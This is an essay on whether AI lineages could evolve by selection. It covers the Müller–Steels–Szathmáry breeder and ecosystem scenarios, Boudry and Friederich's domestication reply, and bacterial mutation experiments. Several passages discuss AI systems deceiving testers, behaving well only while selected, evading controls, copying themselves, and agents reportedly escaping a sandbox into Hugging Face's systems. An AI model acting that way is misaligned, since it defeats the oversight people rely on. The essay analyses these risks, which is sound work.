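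Hendrycks's argument is stronger for traits that customers cannot observe. Otis could show that his safety brake worked by cutting the lift's rope in front of a crowd, but a customer cannot easily test whether an adviser who knows more than they do is telling the truth. When people train a model by rewarding the answers they believe to be true, a model that confirms their mistakes can score higher than one that corrects them. People then favour systems that appear useful, whether or not they are.

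He also considers whether selection might favour altruism instead, as it sometimes does in nature. He thinks this unlikely, because a few selfish members can exploit a population of altruists and out-reproduce them. He accepts, however, that if companies and countries coordinated to an unprecedented degree, they could remove the competition that drives the process.

### Evolvable AI and its two scenarios

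In *Evolvable AI*, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in April 2026, the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels say more about when selection would favour harmful traits. In the abstract, which The Living Library reprints, they define evolvable AI as systems whose components, learning rules and deployment conditions can themselves undergo Darwinian evolution. Under this definition, a lineage could evolve in how it learns, or in where and how people run it, as well as in its models' parameters.

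Populations of copying machines could evolve in two scenarios. In the breeder scenario, humans set the criteria for success and control reproduction. Developers already work this way when they generate many versions of a prompt, the text that instructs a language model, and keep those that score best. In the ecosystem scenario, selection comes from an open environment and humans gradually lose control. Variants that persist, seize resources or evade constraints become more common because these traits help them spread, even if nobody wants them to.

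This distinction fixes much of the weakness in Hendrycks's inference. When nobody chooses which variants to copy, any heritable trait that increases copying tends to spread, and obedience spreads only if it helps. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry claim that selfish replication then reliably produces cheating, parasitism, deception and manipulation. They rely partly on digital organisms such as those in Tierra, a computer world in which some programs evolved to exploit their neighbours' copying code. Those parasites exploited only other programs, not people. Extending the result to humans requires assuming that manipulating them would help an AI system spread, as it might if people control the computers it needs.

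Many real cases fall between the two scenarios. *Real-World Robot Evolution* sorts evolving robots into four groups by whether humans help with selection and whether humans help with reproduction. This classification still does not capture Butler's looms, where people do all the selecting and building but nobody controls the outcome. Similarly, thousands of people choose, alter and copy open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, and no one can recall a version that proves harmful. *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution*, The Brighter Side of News' account of the paper, reports that Müller, Steels and Szathmáry cite this decentralised copying against the objection that AI evolution still resembles domestication.

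### How breeders could lose control

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry consider the breeder scenario less likely to end in catastrophe, but not safe. They compare AI with livestock in *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a statement by Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research. A cow that gives more milk is no better at escaping from the farm, so farmers can breed for milk indefinitely without losing control. AI developers breed for cognitive ability, which may also help a system deceive or evade them.

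The size of this effect depends on how closely the traits are linked. Suppose developers raise the average test score by one standard deviation in each generation, and the correlation between test scores and skill at evasion is 0.3. If offspring inherit both traits fully and the link persists, evasive skill rises by 0.3 standard deviations per generation, or 3 after ten generations, although nobody selected for it. With no correlation, it does not rise. The correlation is presumably near zero for cows but may well be positive for AI, since deceiving someone takes some of the same abilities as other difficult tasks. A greater ability to deceive does not necessarily make an AI more likely to do so, however, and developers can also select against the tendency to deceive.

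They can do that only if they can detect it. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, point out that tests of complex AI systems are "phenotypic". Testers observe what a system does because they cannot yet read everything it would do from its parameters. They may therefore miss rare failures. A failure that occurs once in a million requests has about a 1% chance of appearing in 10,000 tests, but in a system that handles a billion requests a day, it would occur about 1,000 times a day.

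Müller and colleagues also describe how one scenario could lead to the other. A system that deceives people gains leverage over them, which could help it acquire the ability to replicate with heritable variation outside human control. Some AI systems have already copied themselves in tests, but Müller and colleagues concede that this did not result from evolution.

Such a system would not need to be as intelligent as a human. The rabies virus has no intelligence, yet it changes the behaviour of mammals in ways that help it spread. Cyanobacteria, the microbes that began releasing oxygen into the air billions of years ago, made much of the planet uninhabitable for earlier forms of life merely by growing. *Robot Evolution* had already argued similarly that physical robots could do significant harm with the intelligence of an animal, especially in large cooperating groups. In a passage that Boudry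 quotes in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry therefore suggest that the critical milestone may be the level of complexity at which AI can evolve towards still greater complexity. This resembles the threshold that von Neumann proposed for machines that build machines.

### Variation that outruns mutation

If AI systems did evolve, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry expect them to do so much faster than organisms, partly because they would not have to wait for useful mutations. For example, an AI system could write what it has learned into the parameters or instructions its successors receive, whereas a blacksmith's children are not born knowing how to forge iron.

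Lineages could also exchange parts. Engineers can add a skill to a large model by attaching an adapter, a small set of extra parameters, and they can merge related models by combining their parameters. One lineage can then acquire an ability that another has evolved, as bacteria do when they pick up a gene for antibiotic resistance from an unrelated strain. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* explains that a language model might go further by predicting what function it needs to survive and replicate, then finding code that provides it. The paper compares such borrowing to cancer, which takes over developmental programs already in its host's genome.

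Designed changes are directed variation, and so are learned changes if the learning favours what is expected to help. An exchange of modules is directed only if a person or program picks the module because it seems useful. Drexler's argument from brittleness applies only to random errors, so a brittle plan is little protection against a machine that can redesign itself and make all the matching changes at once. Making the machine reject unsigned revisions gives some protection, unless it can obtain the key or remove the check.

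When Taylor and Dorin wrote *The Next Evolution*, they knew of no serious scientific work on self-designing machines. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry can point to AlphaEvolve and the Darwin Gödel Machine, which write new code, test it and build on the versions that succeed. According to The Brighter Side of News, they acknowledge that such work remains largely in sandboxes, isolated computing environments under human oversight. A system's ability to improve its code in a sandbox does not yet show that a population of such systems would evolve outside one.

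### A new major transition?

Szathmáry and John Maynard Smith introduced the idea of major evolutionary transitions in a 1995 book, describing rare events that change how living things store information or what counts as an individual. Separate genes joined into chromosomes, and single cells joined into animals and plants. A muscle cell does not start a lineage of its own, so selection acts largely on the whole animal.

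Müller, Steels and Szathmáry see early signs of another transition in AI. Complexity is growing, adapters and merges provide new forms of heredity, and teams of AI agents are beginning to work as larger units. The three speak of a possible "Life 2.0", but say AI has yet to cross two thresholds. AI systems cannot maintain themselves and rely on humans for power, hardware and repairs, and deployment policies still limit open-ended evolution.

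The evidence from teams is the weakest of these signs. *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI* distinguishes transitions that only change how information is stored from those that also create a new, higher-level unit of selection. A team of agents is such a unit only if teams reproduce as wholes and pass on their differences. If a company assembles a new team for each job from whichever agents are available, the team has no descendants, and selection acts on the agents or on the company's method for combining them.

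### Limits on replication

The paper's proposals address three of the ingredients of evolution:

- To restrict replication, humans would have to approve any deployment and any step by which a system sets itself up on a new computer.
- To control heredity, developers would treat model variants as genetic material, record where each adapter or merge came from, and review it before use.
- To change selection, regulators and developers would test routinely for deception, so that deceptive systems spread less than honest ones.

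Licences, staged releases and audits would support these measures. None of them is meant to eliminate variation, which is the central aim of Freitas and Merkle's precautions.

The HUN-REN statement calls for absolute and complete human control of reproduction, on the grounds that imperfect control will select most strongly for traits that allow escape, as antibiotics select for resistance. *Evolving AI* (2026), a commentary on the paper, extends the concern to sandboxes, where a system might evolve to appear safe until its testers release it.

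Suppose that deceptive systems would leave 20% more copies than honest ones if nobody tested them, and that a test removes 90% of them. They leave 0.12 copies for every copy an honest system leaves, and they die out. A deceptive variant that always passes the test keeps its 20% advantage and can grow from one system in a million to half the population in about 76 generations. If the test removes 99% of ordinary deceivers instead, the undetectable variant still has the same 20% advantage over honest systems, but there are fewer deceivers from which it could arise. Stricter control can therefore delay escape even when it is imperfect. Smallpox is an encouraging precedent, because the virus died out without evolving a way around the vaccine, even though vaccination never reached everyone. Boudry notes, however, that smallpox is the only infectious disease that humans have eradicated after centuries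 of effort.

Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, object that regulators cannot use the distinction between breeder and ecosystem scenarios until someone makes it measurable. One useful measure would be the average number of unapproved copies each escaped system leaves. If it is 0.5, an escaped system and its descendants number two on average, and the lineage soon ends. If it is 0.99, they number 100 on average, which gives the lineage far more chances to produce a variant that leaves more than one copy. Imperfect control can end a lineage, but the closer the average is to one, the more likely the lineage is to produce such a variant before it ends.

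## The case that design takes the place of blind evolution

Hendrycks argues that AI development meets Lewontin's three conditions and will therefore produce machines that put their own survival first. Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, agree that it meets the conditions but deny that selfish machines follow. Friederich worries more about AI than Boudry does. In *The Selfish Machine*, a summary for general readers, Boudry (2025) reports that Friederich now worries less that evolution will make AI selfish, and that he himself takes the possibility more seriously than he did.

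Boudry and Friederich accuse Hendrycks of using "natural selection" in two senses. In the broad sense, it is any process that meets Lewontin's conditions, including a farmer's choice of which cows to breed from. In the narrow sense, it is what happens in the wild, where nobody chooses. Hendrycks needs only the broad sense to show that AI systems undergo natural selection. But the evidence that selection produces selfish creatures comes mostly from the wild, so his conclusion depends on the narrow sense. In an appendix, he sets the difference aside, as Godfrey-Smith does. Boudry and Friederich reply that the difference greatly affects what kind of machine results, even though it doesn't affect whether Lewontin's conditions hold.

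This criticism addresses only part of the argument. Hendrycks also gives economic reasons to expect that people will choose selfish systems, and those reasons need a separate answer.

### Darwinian spaces

Boudry and Friederich take their framework from Godfrey-Smith's 2009 book on Darwinian populations. According to the review *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Godfrey-Smith calls any population that can evolve by natural selection Darwinian, and separates paradigm cases from marginal ones. He compares populations by properties that come in degrees, with each property as an axis of a graph. Each population is a point in this "Darwinian space", and the paradigm cases lie together in one corner.

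One axis is copying fidelity, and another is the smoothness of the fitness landscape, which is high when small changes in a description make only small changes in fitness. Drexler's brittle machines would score very low on smoothness. A third axis is how far success depends on an individual's own features. If two identical asteroid factories land on different rocks, and one leaves ten times as many offspring because its rock holds more iron, selection has no difference between the factories to act on.

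Boudry and Friederich list several marginal cases. Empires grow at different rates but have no offspring in any clear sense. Most computer viruses spread at different rates but do not mutate, so they are similar to the identical factories.

AI development differs in several ways from paradigm cases of Darwinian evolution. In organisms, mutations arise from errors in copying DNA. A trained model is a computer file that engineers normally copy without error, so a new model differs from the old one because developers changed something or because training involves some chance. Boudry and Friederich complain that Hendrycks never makes clear whether he expects variation to come from copying errors or from designers.

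Design also takes larger steps than blind evolution. Organisms change mostly through small genetic differences, although a single mutation can occasionally give an animal an extra limb. Developers can replace most of a system at once because they have some idea of what the replacement will do. Aircraft designers likewise relied partly on trial and error and partly on the laws of aerodynamics.

AI companies also copy their competitors, and openly published models make this easier. As a result, AI lineages mix, whereas animals get nearly all their genes from their parents, so their lineages form a branching tree. Boudry and Friederich think that natural selection weakens as lineages mix. If one company finds a better training method and its rivals adopt it within six months, the method spreads, but the inventor's line of models has little time to displace the others.

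However, a population's distance from the paradigm corner does not measure how safe it is. Borrowing lets a harmful trait spread between lineages, as antibiotic resistance does in bacteria, and large steps let a lineage change faster than it would by mutation. The reassuring part of the argument therefore depends on another axis, foresight, which Boudry and Friederich also consider the most important.

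### Direction of variation and direction of selection

Designers can use foresight to decide both which changes to try and which results to keep. Boudry and Friederich argue that the choice of what to keep matters more, because it determines which traits are advantageous.

Suppose a mutation that makes dogs aggressive arises equally at random in the wild and in a kennel. In the wild, aggressive dogs raise five pups for every four that docile dogs raise. They would do the same in the kennel, but the breeder removes nine in ten aggressive dogs before they can mate. If pups take after their parents completely, then over ten generations the ratio of aggressive to docile dogs grows about ninefold in the wild and falls to about a billionth of its starting value in the kennel.

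Darwin opened *On the Origin of Species* with breeders to show that nature could achieve what they achieve without any intention. He described unconscious selection as an intermediate case, in which people keep the animals they like best and gradually change the breed without planning to. He also noted that people select traits for their own benefit, whereas natural selection preserves traits that benefit the organism. Boudry and Friederich build on this difference.

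### Dogs, cats and control of reproduction

Dogs meet Lewontin's conditions. They vary in temperament, pups resemble their parents, and some dogs leave more pups than others. Yet breeders have made most of them friendly and obedient, partly by killing dogs that attacked people or keeping them from mating.

Biologists usually count an animal as domesticated if people control its reproduction. Animals that escape and choose their own mates again have gone feral. Domestication comes in degrees, and house cats are at best partly domesticated, because most roam and mate as they please. By this criterion, Boudry and Friederich consider AI systems domesticated. People at OpenAI decided to build and release GPT-5; GPT-4 did not produce it by competing with other models and copying itself with small changes. AI systems that come from an evolutionary search inside a laboratory also count as domesticated,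 as long as the developers decide when to start and stop the search and which results to use.

Boudry and Friederich claim only that the result of domestication depends on what the breeder wants, so domesticated AI systems can still be dangerous. Some breeders want vicious dogs and get them, and an army that selects AI systems for killing would be a breeder in the same sense.

They also warn that the biologists' sense of "selfish" can mislead. In that sense, the genes of cocker spaniels manipulate people by giving the dogs floppy ears. This description is not wrong, but it adds nothing to the explanation that people like floppy ears, and it does not imply that spaniels are selfish.

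Boudry notes that after thousands of years of domestication, dogs still bite and cattle still struggle at slaughter, because breeders have only partly overwritten instincts that evolved in the wild. AI systems have no wild ancestors from which to inherit such instincts, but developers train them on text written by people who have them, and Boudry himself blames this text when language models produce threats or lies.

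### What breeders cannot see

Testers can judge an AI system only by what it does, as a breeder judges a dog. Boudry and Friederich raise this difficulty, noting that engineers understand aeroplanes and nuclear reactors much better than they understand large models. They answer that such limited understanding was normal for most of history. Farmers bred crops for thousands of years without knowing what a gene was, but they still chose which plants to sow.

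Their own example of potato breeding shows the limits of this answer. Breeders sometimes reactivated a dormant gene by accident and produced a poisonous variety. They still controlled the plants' reproduction but failed to get what they selected for. The mistake was tolerable because the first bad harvest hurt few people and the breeders could stop planting the variety. Opacity is more dangerous when the first failure may be very large.

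Unlike a potato, an AI system might know that people are testing it. If it has "situational awareness", meaning an accurate picture of what it is and how people train it, it might work out what its selectors want. It could then behave well because they are selecting it, and behave differently once they stop. Boudry and Friederich accept that a selfish system of this kind would try to subvert its own domestication. But they object that the scenario is close to circular, since a system has no reason to hide selfish aims unless it already has them. They add that the selfishness would count as Darwinian only if it built up over many generations without the designers selecting against it, and they know of no compelling reason to expect that.

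The objection holds against the claim that selection by humans creates the selfish aims. But the aims could arise in another way, for instance by accident during training, and selection on behaviour might then fail to remove them. Suppose ten of a thousand variants have a slight preference for their own survival that doesn't affect their test results. If the developers keep the hundred best performers, they should expect to keep about one of the ten, so the preference stays as common as before. If the preference makes a system try harder in tests, it becomes more common. Boudry and Friederich set aside scenarios without a gradual build-up because these don't involve natural selection, but they admit that the distinction would be small consolation after a catastrophe.

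### Markets as breeders

Competition may push companies towards a dangerous product even if each of them wants a safe one, because nobody controls a market the way a breeder controls which dogs mate. Hendrycks relies on this possibility, and Boudry and Friederich respond to it with the history of two other risky technologies.

Airlines compete hard, yet flying has become much safer because passengers want safe flights and regulators enforce standards. The bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie in 1988 exposed serious security failures, and the legal settlements contributed to the airline's bankruptcy. Nuclear power has become one of the safest energy sources per unit of energy, even counting its accidents, although critics predicted that competition between operators would erode safety. Boudry largely credits public fear of radiation, which he thinks has made the rules too strict.

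These cases show that competition does not always erode safety, but the outcome depends on who selects the design. Airline passengers share the risk, and crashes are widely reported. People who live near a reactor don't choose its design, so regulators have to select on their behalf. A company that buys an AI system may profit from it while other people bear the harm, so its position is more like the reactor operator's than the passenger's. Boudry and Friederich accept this condition, and claim that competition can improve safety where customers want it or where regulation and liability law reward it.

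They also concede that AI is harder to regulate than a nuclear reactor. Reactor inspectors can concentrate on a few well-understood failures, such as a loss of coolant, but nobody can list in advance all the ways a general-purpose system might do harm. They still see no reason why this should favour selfishness, because a system with many uses also has to pass many tests that people designed.

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry object that nobody centrally controls the copying of open-weight models. In the essay on brooms, Boudry replies that domestication rarely had a central plan either. Thousands of medieval farmers and dog owners shaped their crops and animals, often without meaning to. Dogs became very diverse because their owners wanted different things. Boudry expects that varied users would likewise pull AI in many directions rather than towards one selfish type.

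However, different aims can have the same by-product. The owners of a companion program, a sales program and a game all gain if users find the programs hard to give up. The three biologists and AI researchers make a similar point with cannabis and sugar beet, asking who controlled whom when people bred the plants for more intoxicant and more sugar. Boudry accepts that products of this kind can do harm, as cigarettes have, but attributes the harm to people who seek profit. This identifies who is responsible but does not show that the people affected are in control.

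### Machines that design their successors

Boudry and Friederich doubt that blind selection would take over even if AI systems escaped human control and copied themselves. A sufficiently intelligent system could plan its own successors, decide which features to add and discard designs that did not meet its criteria. Such a system would be feral, because people would no longer control its reproduction, but its evolution would not be blind. They ask why machines far more intelligent than people would rely on slow trial and error.

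Boudry and Friederich see the replacement of blind evolution by design as the continuation of a trend. People and their livestock make up more than 96% of the mass of all mammals, and people have partly taken over the evolution of both. Breeders direct the evolution of livestock, while lower infant mortality and lower birth rates have weakened natural selection among humans. The philosopher Daniel Dennett described a similar change in culture, which he called "de-Darwinizing", as people came to revise laws, languages and musical instruments deliberately instead of just passing them on. Boudry and Friederich tentatively suggest that if human intelligence has reduced the role of blind selection this much, greater intelligence should reduce it further.

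Self-designing machines appeared in fiction long before AI researchers could attempt them. In *The Next Evolution*, Taylor and Dorin cite S. Fowler Wright, John W. Campbell and Philip K. Dick, who imagined that each generation of machines would design a better one and so speed up the process. Taylor and Dorin describe several ways machines could depart from biological inheritance. A parent could deliberately change its offspring's description, or copy the state of its own control system, including everything it had learned, into its offspring. Most radically, it could design an improved machine from scratch. Taylor and Dorin note that others have questioned whether machines that reproduce by inspecting their own bodies would be reliable, and that comparing the inheritance of acquired traits with ordinary mutation and selection needs much more research.

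All of these methods direct variation, but they leave open who directs selection, which Boudry and Friederich consider more important. If a hundred factories on an asteroid each planned their successors carefully, and ninety-nine designed them to last while one designed them to copy quickly, the quick copiers would take most of the ore, although ninety-nine of the planners wanted something else. Something similar happens in Dick's story *Second Variety* (1953), where automatic factories design new kinds of robot to kill enemy soldiers, and one kind ends up building bombs to destroy the others.

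Planning would therefore replace blind selection only if one machine, or a group that kept its agreements, controlled copying across the whole population. Boudry and Friederich's question about superintelligent machines is persuasive for a single system with no rivals. If there were many rivals, each could control its own designs but not the outcome of the competition. Boudry and Friederich do accept that AI systems that copied themselves and competed for computing time and money would be highly undesirable.

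### The 2026 exchange in PNAS

The paper on evolvable AI by Müller, Steels and Szathmáry brought this argument to the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS). Boudry condensed his essay on brooms into a letter, *Domesticated, not feral*, and the journal published the three authors' reply in July 2026. Both sides distinguish breeding from uncontrolled evolution and regard uncontrolled evolution of AI as dangerous, but they disagree about how close it is.

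Boudry thinks the original paper overstates the danger. The paper describes some current techniques as "edging closer" to an ecosystem. The most striking example is the Darwin Gödel Machine, whose agents rewrite their own code. Boudry points out that people chose the two sets of programming tasks that largely determine which agents produce offspring. None of the agents reproduces outside the experiment.

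He also disputes the claim that breeding for cognitive ability will make AI harder to control. Programmers have improved chess programs for decades, and the programs now beat every grandmaster but are no harder to switch off. But a chess program has no information about its operators or the computer it runs on, so the example is weak evidence about systems that have this information.

In their reply, Müller and colleagues appeal to the precautionary principle of the 1992 Rio Declaration, under which scientific uncertainty does not justify delaying cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible harm. Their examples of self-copying systems come from two recent reports. In one, AI systems replicated themselves without being explicitly told to. In the other, models copied themselves to other computers by exploiting security flaws. Müller and colleagues concede that none of this came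 from evolution, but argue that it opens a route to the ecosystem scenario.

Boudry replies in *What Does AI Want?* that precaution also has downsides. Opposition to nuclear power, for example, led to more deaths from fossil-fuel pollution. But he makes an exception for catastrophic and irreversible risks, and he supports a ban on releasing self-replicating AI agents. The disagreement about the principle therefore doesn't affect the case for that ban. It matters more for broader regulation, which could delay useful systems along with harmful ones.

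Boudry grants that testers judge AI systems by their behaviour, and repeats that breeders always did the same. He concedes less about deception, where he contrasts language models with moths. A moth whose wings mimic something else deceives predators in the biological sense, because the genes for the pattern spread when the trick works. Boudry argues that a language model's future copies do not depend on whether it fools anyone. This fits poorly with the essay on brooms, where he argues that deception reduces a model's fitness because developers retrain models that show it. If getting caught reduces the number of copies a model leaves, undetected deception that pleases customers could increase it.

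The two sides also disagreed about the original paper's comparison with COVID-19, which raised the question of whether AI was approaching a "Wuhan moment". Boudry objected that the virus came from a lineage with a very long history of selection in wild animals, while AI has evolved only under human control. Müller and colleagues agree about the virus and say that AI may be only at the first steps. They meant the comparison to show that people knew the routes by which new animal diseases reach humans and could have restricted them. Boudry doubts that anyone had mapped all the routes, and thinks it would be just as hard to predict which feral AI systems might cause trouble.

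Boudry's largest concession is that he finds it plausible that someone will eventually release self-replicating AI, by accident or on purpose, and that it would be very hard to eradicate. He expects a long contest like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, in which domesticated AI systems help hunt the feral ones and neither side wins permanently.

A reader of Boudry's later essay objected that the boundary had already collapsed. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped an isolated test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The incident shows that developers can lose control of what their systems do. By Boudry's criterion, the agents would have gone feral only if they had also taken control of their own reproduction, and they would have begun to evolve only if their copies had inherited differences that affected further copying.

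## How random variation is in living things

People who contrast evolution with design usually assume that natural mutations are random. "Random" commonly means one of three things here: that nobody can predict a mutation, that every part of the genome is equally likely to mutate, or that a mutation is no more likely to occur when it would be useful. A loaded die favours some faces, so it is not random in the second sense. It is still random in the other two, because nobody can predict a roll and a six is no more likely when the die's owner needs one.

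Mutation differs from design only in being blind to what would be useful. Like mutations, an engineer's revisions can be hard to predict and can affect some parts of a plan more often than others. Vasylenko and Livnat (2026), in *An abstract model of nonrandom, non-Lamarckian mutation in evolution*, also use "random" to mean blind, but they argue that real mutation is not blind. Mutation is certainly more likely in some places than in others. In mammals, for example, the DNA letter C mutates roughly ten times as often as usual when a G follows it. Whether mutation is blind is harder to test, because useful mutations are rare and selection makes them common soon after they appear.

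### The fluctuation test

When a virus infects the *E. coli* in a flask, the cloudy broth clears as the bacteria die. Hours later it often turns cloudy again, because a few resistant bacteria have survived and multiplied. In the early 1940s, bacteriologists disagreed about where the survivors came from. Some thought contact with the virus made a few cells resistant and their offspring inherited the resistance. Others thought a few cells had mutated before contact and the virus merely killed the rest. Testing individual cells could not settle the matter, because a survivor's offspring would be resistant either way.

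Luria and Delbrück (1943), in *Mutations of Bacteria from Virus Sensitivity to Virus Resistance*, first tried to measure how the proportion of resistant cells changed as a culture grew. Their counts varied so much from day to day that the results seemed useless. They eventually realised that mutation would produce this variation, and that they could use it to test for mutation.

Suppose a biologist grows many small cultures from a few cells each, then adds the virus. If contact with the virus causes resistance, every cell has the same tiny chance of surviving. The number of survivors per culture then follows a Poisson distribution, in which the variance (the average squared distance from the mean) equals the mean. With a mean of 29 survivors, about 95% of cultures would have between 18 and 40.

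If resistance comes from mutations during growth, the number of resistant cells in a culture depends on when the mutations occur. A mutation in the last division leaves one resistant cell, but a mutation ten divisions earlier leaves about a thousand. Early mutations are rare because the culture has few cells then. Most cultures should therefore contain few resistant cells or none, while an occasional culture contains many. Luria and Delbrück compared this to a slot machine, which usually pays little but occasionally pays a jackpot. Across cultures, the variance in the number of resistant cells should be much larger than the mean.

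They first checked that their counting method did not create such differences. Ten samples from a single culture had a mean of 16.7 resistant cells and a variance of 15, as expected from chance sampling. The 87 separate cultures in their largest fully counted series had a mean of 28.6 and a variance of about 6,400. Four had more than 200 resistant cells each, and 29 had none. If contact alone caused resistance at this average rate, fewer than one culture in a trillion would have no survivors.

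The fraction of cultures with no resistant cells also gives the mutation rate. If each culture has m mutations on average, a fraction e⁻ᵐ should have none. Here a third had none, so m was about 1.1. Each culture held about 240 million cells, which works out to roughly three mutations to resistance per billion divisions.

The standard deviation in this series was 2.8 times the mean, higher than the 1.5 times their approximate theory predicted. They attributed the gap to an excess of early mutations. The test cannot rule out that contact with the virus also made a few cells resistant. But because a third of the cultures had no resistant cells, contact can account for only about one of the 28.6 resistant cells in an average culture.

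Luria and Delbrück claimed to have proved the point only for the bacterium and virus they studied. Greenspan and Kukan (2024), in *Historical Highlight*, add that Luria and Delbrück were lucky to choose a strain that lacked a working version of an immune system that about half of bacteria may have.

### Replica plating

The fluctuation test gives statistical evidence that resistant cells existed before the virus arrived. *Replica Plating and Indirect Selection of Bacterial Mutants* (Lederberg and Lederberg, 1952) describes a way to show this directly. Joshua Lederberg was the geneticist to whom von Neumann later described his automaton, and Esther Lederberg was Joshua's wife and colleague.

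Joshua and Esther Lederberg grew a film of bacteria on a plate without virus, pressed velveteen onto it, and then pressed the same velveteen onto several plates coated with virus. The fabric picked up cells and set them down in the same arrangement on each new plate. If contact with the virus made cells resistant, resistant colonies should have appeared at different places on each copy. Instead, at least half of them, and often nearly all, appeared at matching places, so the original plate must already have had clusters of resistant cells at those places. The mismatches are only weak evidence that contact caused resistance, since the fabric transferred a small fraction of the cells and could easily miss a small cluster.

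The Lederbergs then took cells from one of the matching places on the original plate, which had never been exposed to the virus. This sample was about a hundred times richer in resistant cells. They grew it in fresh broth, spread it thinly on a new plate and repeated the procedure. After about four rounds, they had a pure culture of resistant bacteria whose ancestors had never encountered the virus. They did this twice, grew each culture for about 100 more generations, and tested 886 colonies from one and 447 from the other. All were resistant. The same method produced bacteria resistant to the antibiotic streptomycin after six rounds.

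The Lederbergs compared the procedure to choosing roosters by how many eggs their female relatives lay. The breeder learns about the rooster without testing it, just as the Lederbergs learned about cells on one plate by exposing those cells' relatives on another.

### Cairns and the starving bacteria

The virus and the antibiotic kill sensitive cells quickly, so a cell that could respond to a threat by mutating might have no time to do so. Cairns, Overbaugh and Miller (1988), in *The origin of mutants*, therefore studied bacteria under slower selection. They used *E. coli* with a defective gene for digesting lactose and gave the cells lactose as their only food. The cells could not grow, but they survived, and over the following days more and more colonies appeared that could digest lactose again. Cairns and his colleagues suggested that cells might have some way of choosing which mutations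 occur.

If starving cells could aim their mutations at the lactose gene, the rest of the genome should be unaffected, so one test is to look for unhelpful mutations elsewhere. *Mutability and Importance of a Hypermutable Cell Subpopulation that Produces Stress-Induced Mutants* reports tests on 3,437 colonies that had recovered. Eight could no longer use the sugar maltose, three could no longer use xylose, and 28 could no longer make a nutrient they needed. These defects affect only a small part of the genome. Extrapolating to the whole genome gives between one and four extra mutations, or clusters of mutations, per recovered cell, whereas an ordinary daughter cell has at most about one chance in 200 of carrying any new mutation.

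Biologists still disagree about the mechanism. Hastings, Slack and colleagues (2004), in *Adaptive Amplification and Point Mutation Are Independent Mechanisms*, found two kinds of recovered cell. Some had a mutation that repaired the gene, while others had more than twenty copies of the defective gene, which still works slightly. One theory is that starvation switches on error-prone DNA repair. Another is that cells with many copies grow slowly on lactose, and each extra copy gives an ordinary mutation another chance to repair the gene. *The σE stress response is required for stress-induced mutation and amplification* argues against the second theory, partly because some colonies of only two cells already consisted entirely of repaired cells.

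Mutations are independent of their effect on fitness in both theories, as *Death and population dynamics affect mutation rate estimates and evolvability under stress* points out. Some cases may not involve starvation. *Gene amplification mutations originate prior to selective stress in Acinetobacter baylyi* describes a soil bacterium that regains the use of a food source in a similar way. Replica plating and the fluctuation test both indicated that the crucial gene duplications had occurred before the food ran out.

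If stress does raise the mutation rate, bacteria mutate more when they most need to change. *Is evolution Darwinian or/and Lamarckian?* (Koonin and Wolf, 2009) calls this "quasi-Lamarckian", after the biologist Jean-Baptiste Lamarck, who held that organisms pass on what they acquire during life. But the increase doesn't favor useful mutations. If starvation makes every mutation a hundred times more likely, that includes the harmful ones, which far outnumber the useful ones.

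### Where mutations occur

Evolution can also affect where mutations occur. Some disease-causing bacteria have short repeated sequences in the genes for their surface proteins. Copying enzymes often slip on such repeats, so these genes switch on and off frequently, and some descendants escape the host's immune system. Each slip happens regardless of whether it would help the bacterium, but slips are common in genes where a change often helps.

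In 2022, Grey Monroe and colleagues reported in *Nature* that the weed *Arabidopsis thaliana* had the opposite bias, towards protecting its important genes. Mutations were about half as frequent inside genes as in the surrounding DNA, and rarer still in essential genes. The team proposed that chemical marks on the proteins that package DNA attract repair enzymes to active genes.

Such a mechanism could plausibly evolve because it would protect many genes at once. If a gene has 1,000 letters and each mutates once in 10⁸ generations, halving the gene's mutation rate prevents at most one harmful mutation per 200,000 offspring. Selection could hardly act on so small a benefit. A repair system that halved the rate in 25,000 such genes would prevent up to one harmful mutation per eight offspring.

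However, the data may not support the conclusion Monroe's team drew. Haoxuan Liu and Jianzhi Zhang found that the study had counted far more mutations than the plant's known mutation rate allows. Many of the extra ones were in runs of a single repeated letter, where sequencing machines often make mistakes, and these apparent mutations alone could have produced the pattern. Liu and Zhang also found no such protection in yeast or humans. Monroe's team has defended its conclusion, but it remains doubtful. Even if it is right, the plant only has fewer mutations where they usually do harm, and does not produce the ones it needs.

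### CRISPR as a directed change

CRISPR, the immune system missing from Luria and Delbrück's strain, is a much clearer exception to blindness, because contact with a virus can cause inherited resistance to it. When a virus infects a bacterium that has this system, the cell may cut out a piece of the virus's DNA, typically about 30 letters long, and insert it into a special region of its own genome. RNA copies of the piece then guide an enzyme that cuts any matching DNA. The bacterium's descendants inherit the piece and resist the same virus.

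CRISPR works rather like the devices von Neumann imagined adding to his automaton to rewrite its description in response to outside stimuli. The change isn't directed in the way an engineer's revision is, because nobody proposes it expecting it to help. It isn't blind either, because the inserted DNA usually matches the threat. But a cell that accidentally inserts a piece of its own DNA may cut up its genome and die.

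Organisms probably have few systems like CRISPR because most problems are harder than recognising a virus. To acquire a longer neck in this way, a giraffe's cells would need a way to identify which changes in DNA lengthen necks. Vasylenko and Livnat call this reverse engineering and give it as a reason to reject Lamarckism in general. CRISPR doesn't need reverse engineering because the virus's DNA is both the thing to recognise and the information needed to recognise it. A bacterium can't use CRISPR to create an enzyme for a new food.

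### Livnat's theory of nonrandom mutation

Adi Livnat argues that much more mutation is nonrandom. In his theory, called interaction-based evolution, the probability of a mutation depends on information that the genome has accumulated over generations, rather than on signals from the present environment. His clearest example is gene fusion, in which two genes join into one. When a cell uses two distant genes together, its DNA bends and brings them close, which should make it easier for them to join. Vasylenko and Livnat cite evidence that genes that work together fuse more often. Such fusions may be more useful than fusions of unrelated genes, so past selection on how genes work together could bias mutation towards useful changes.

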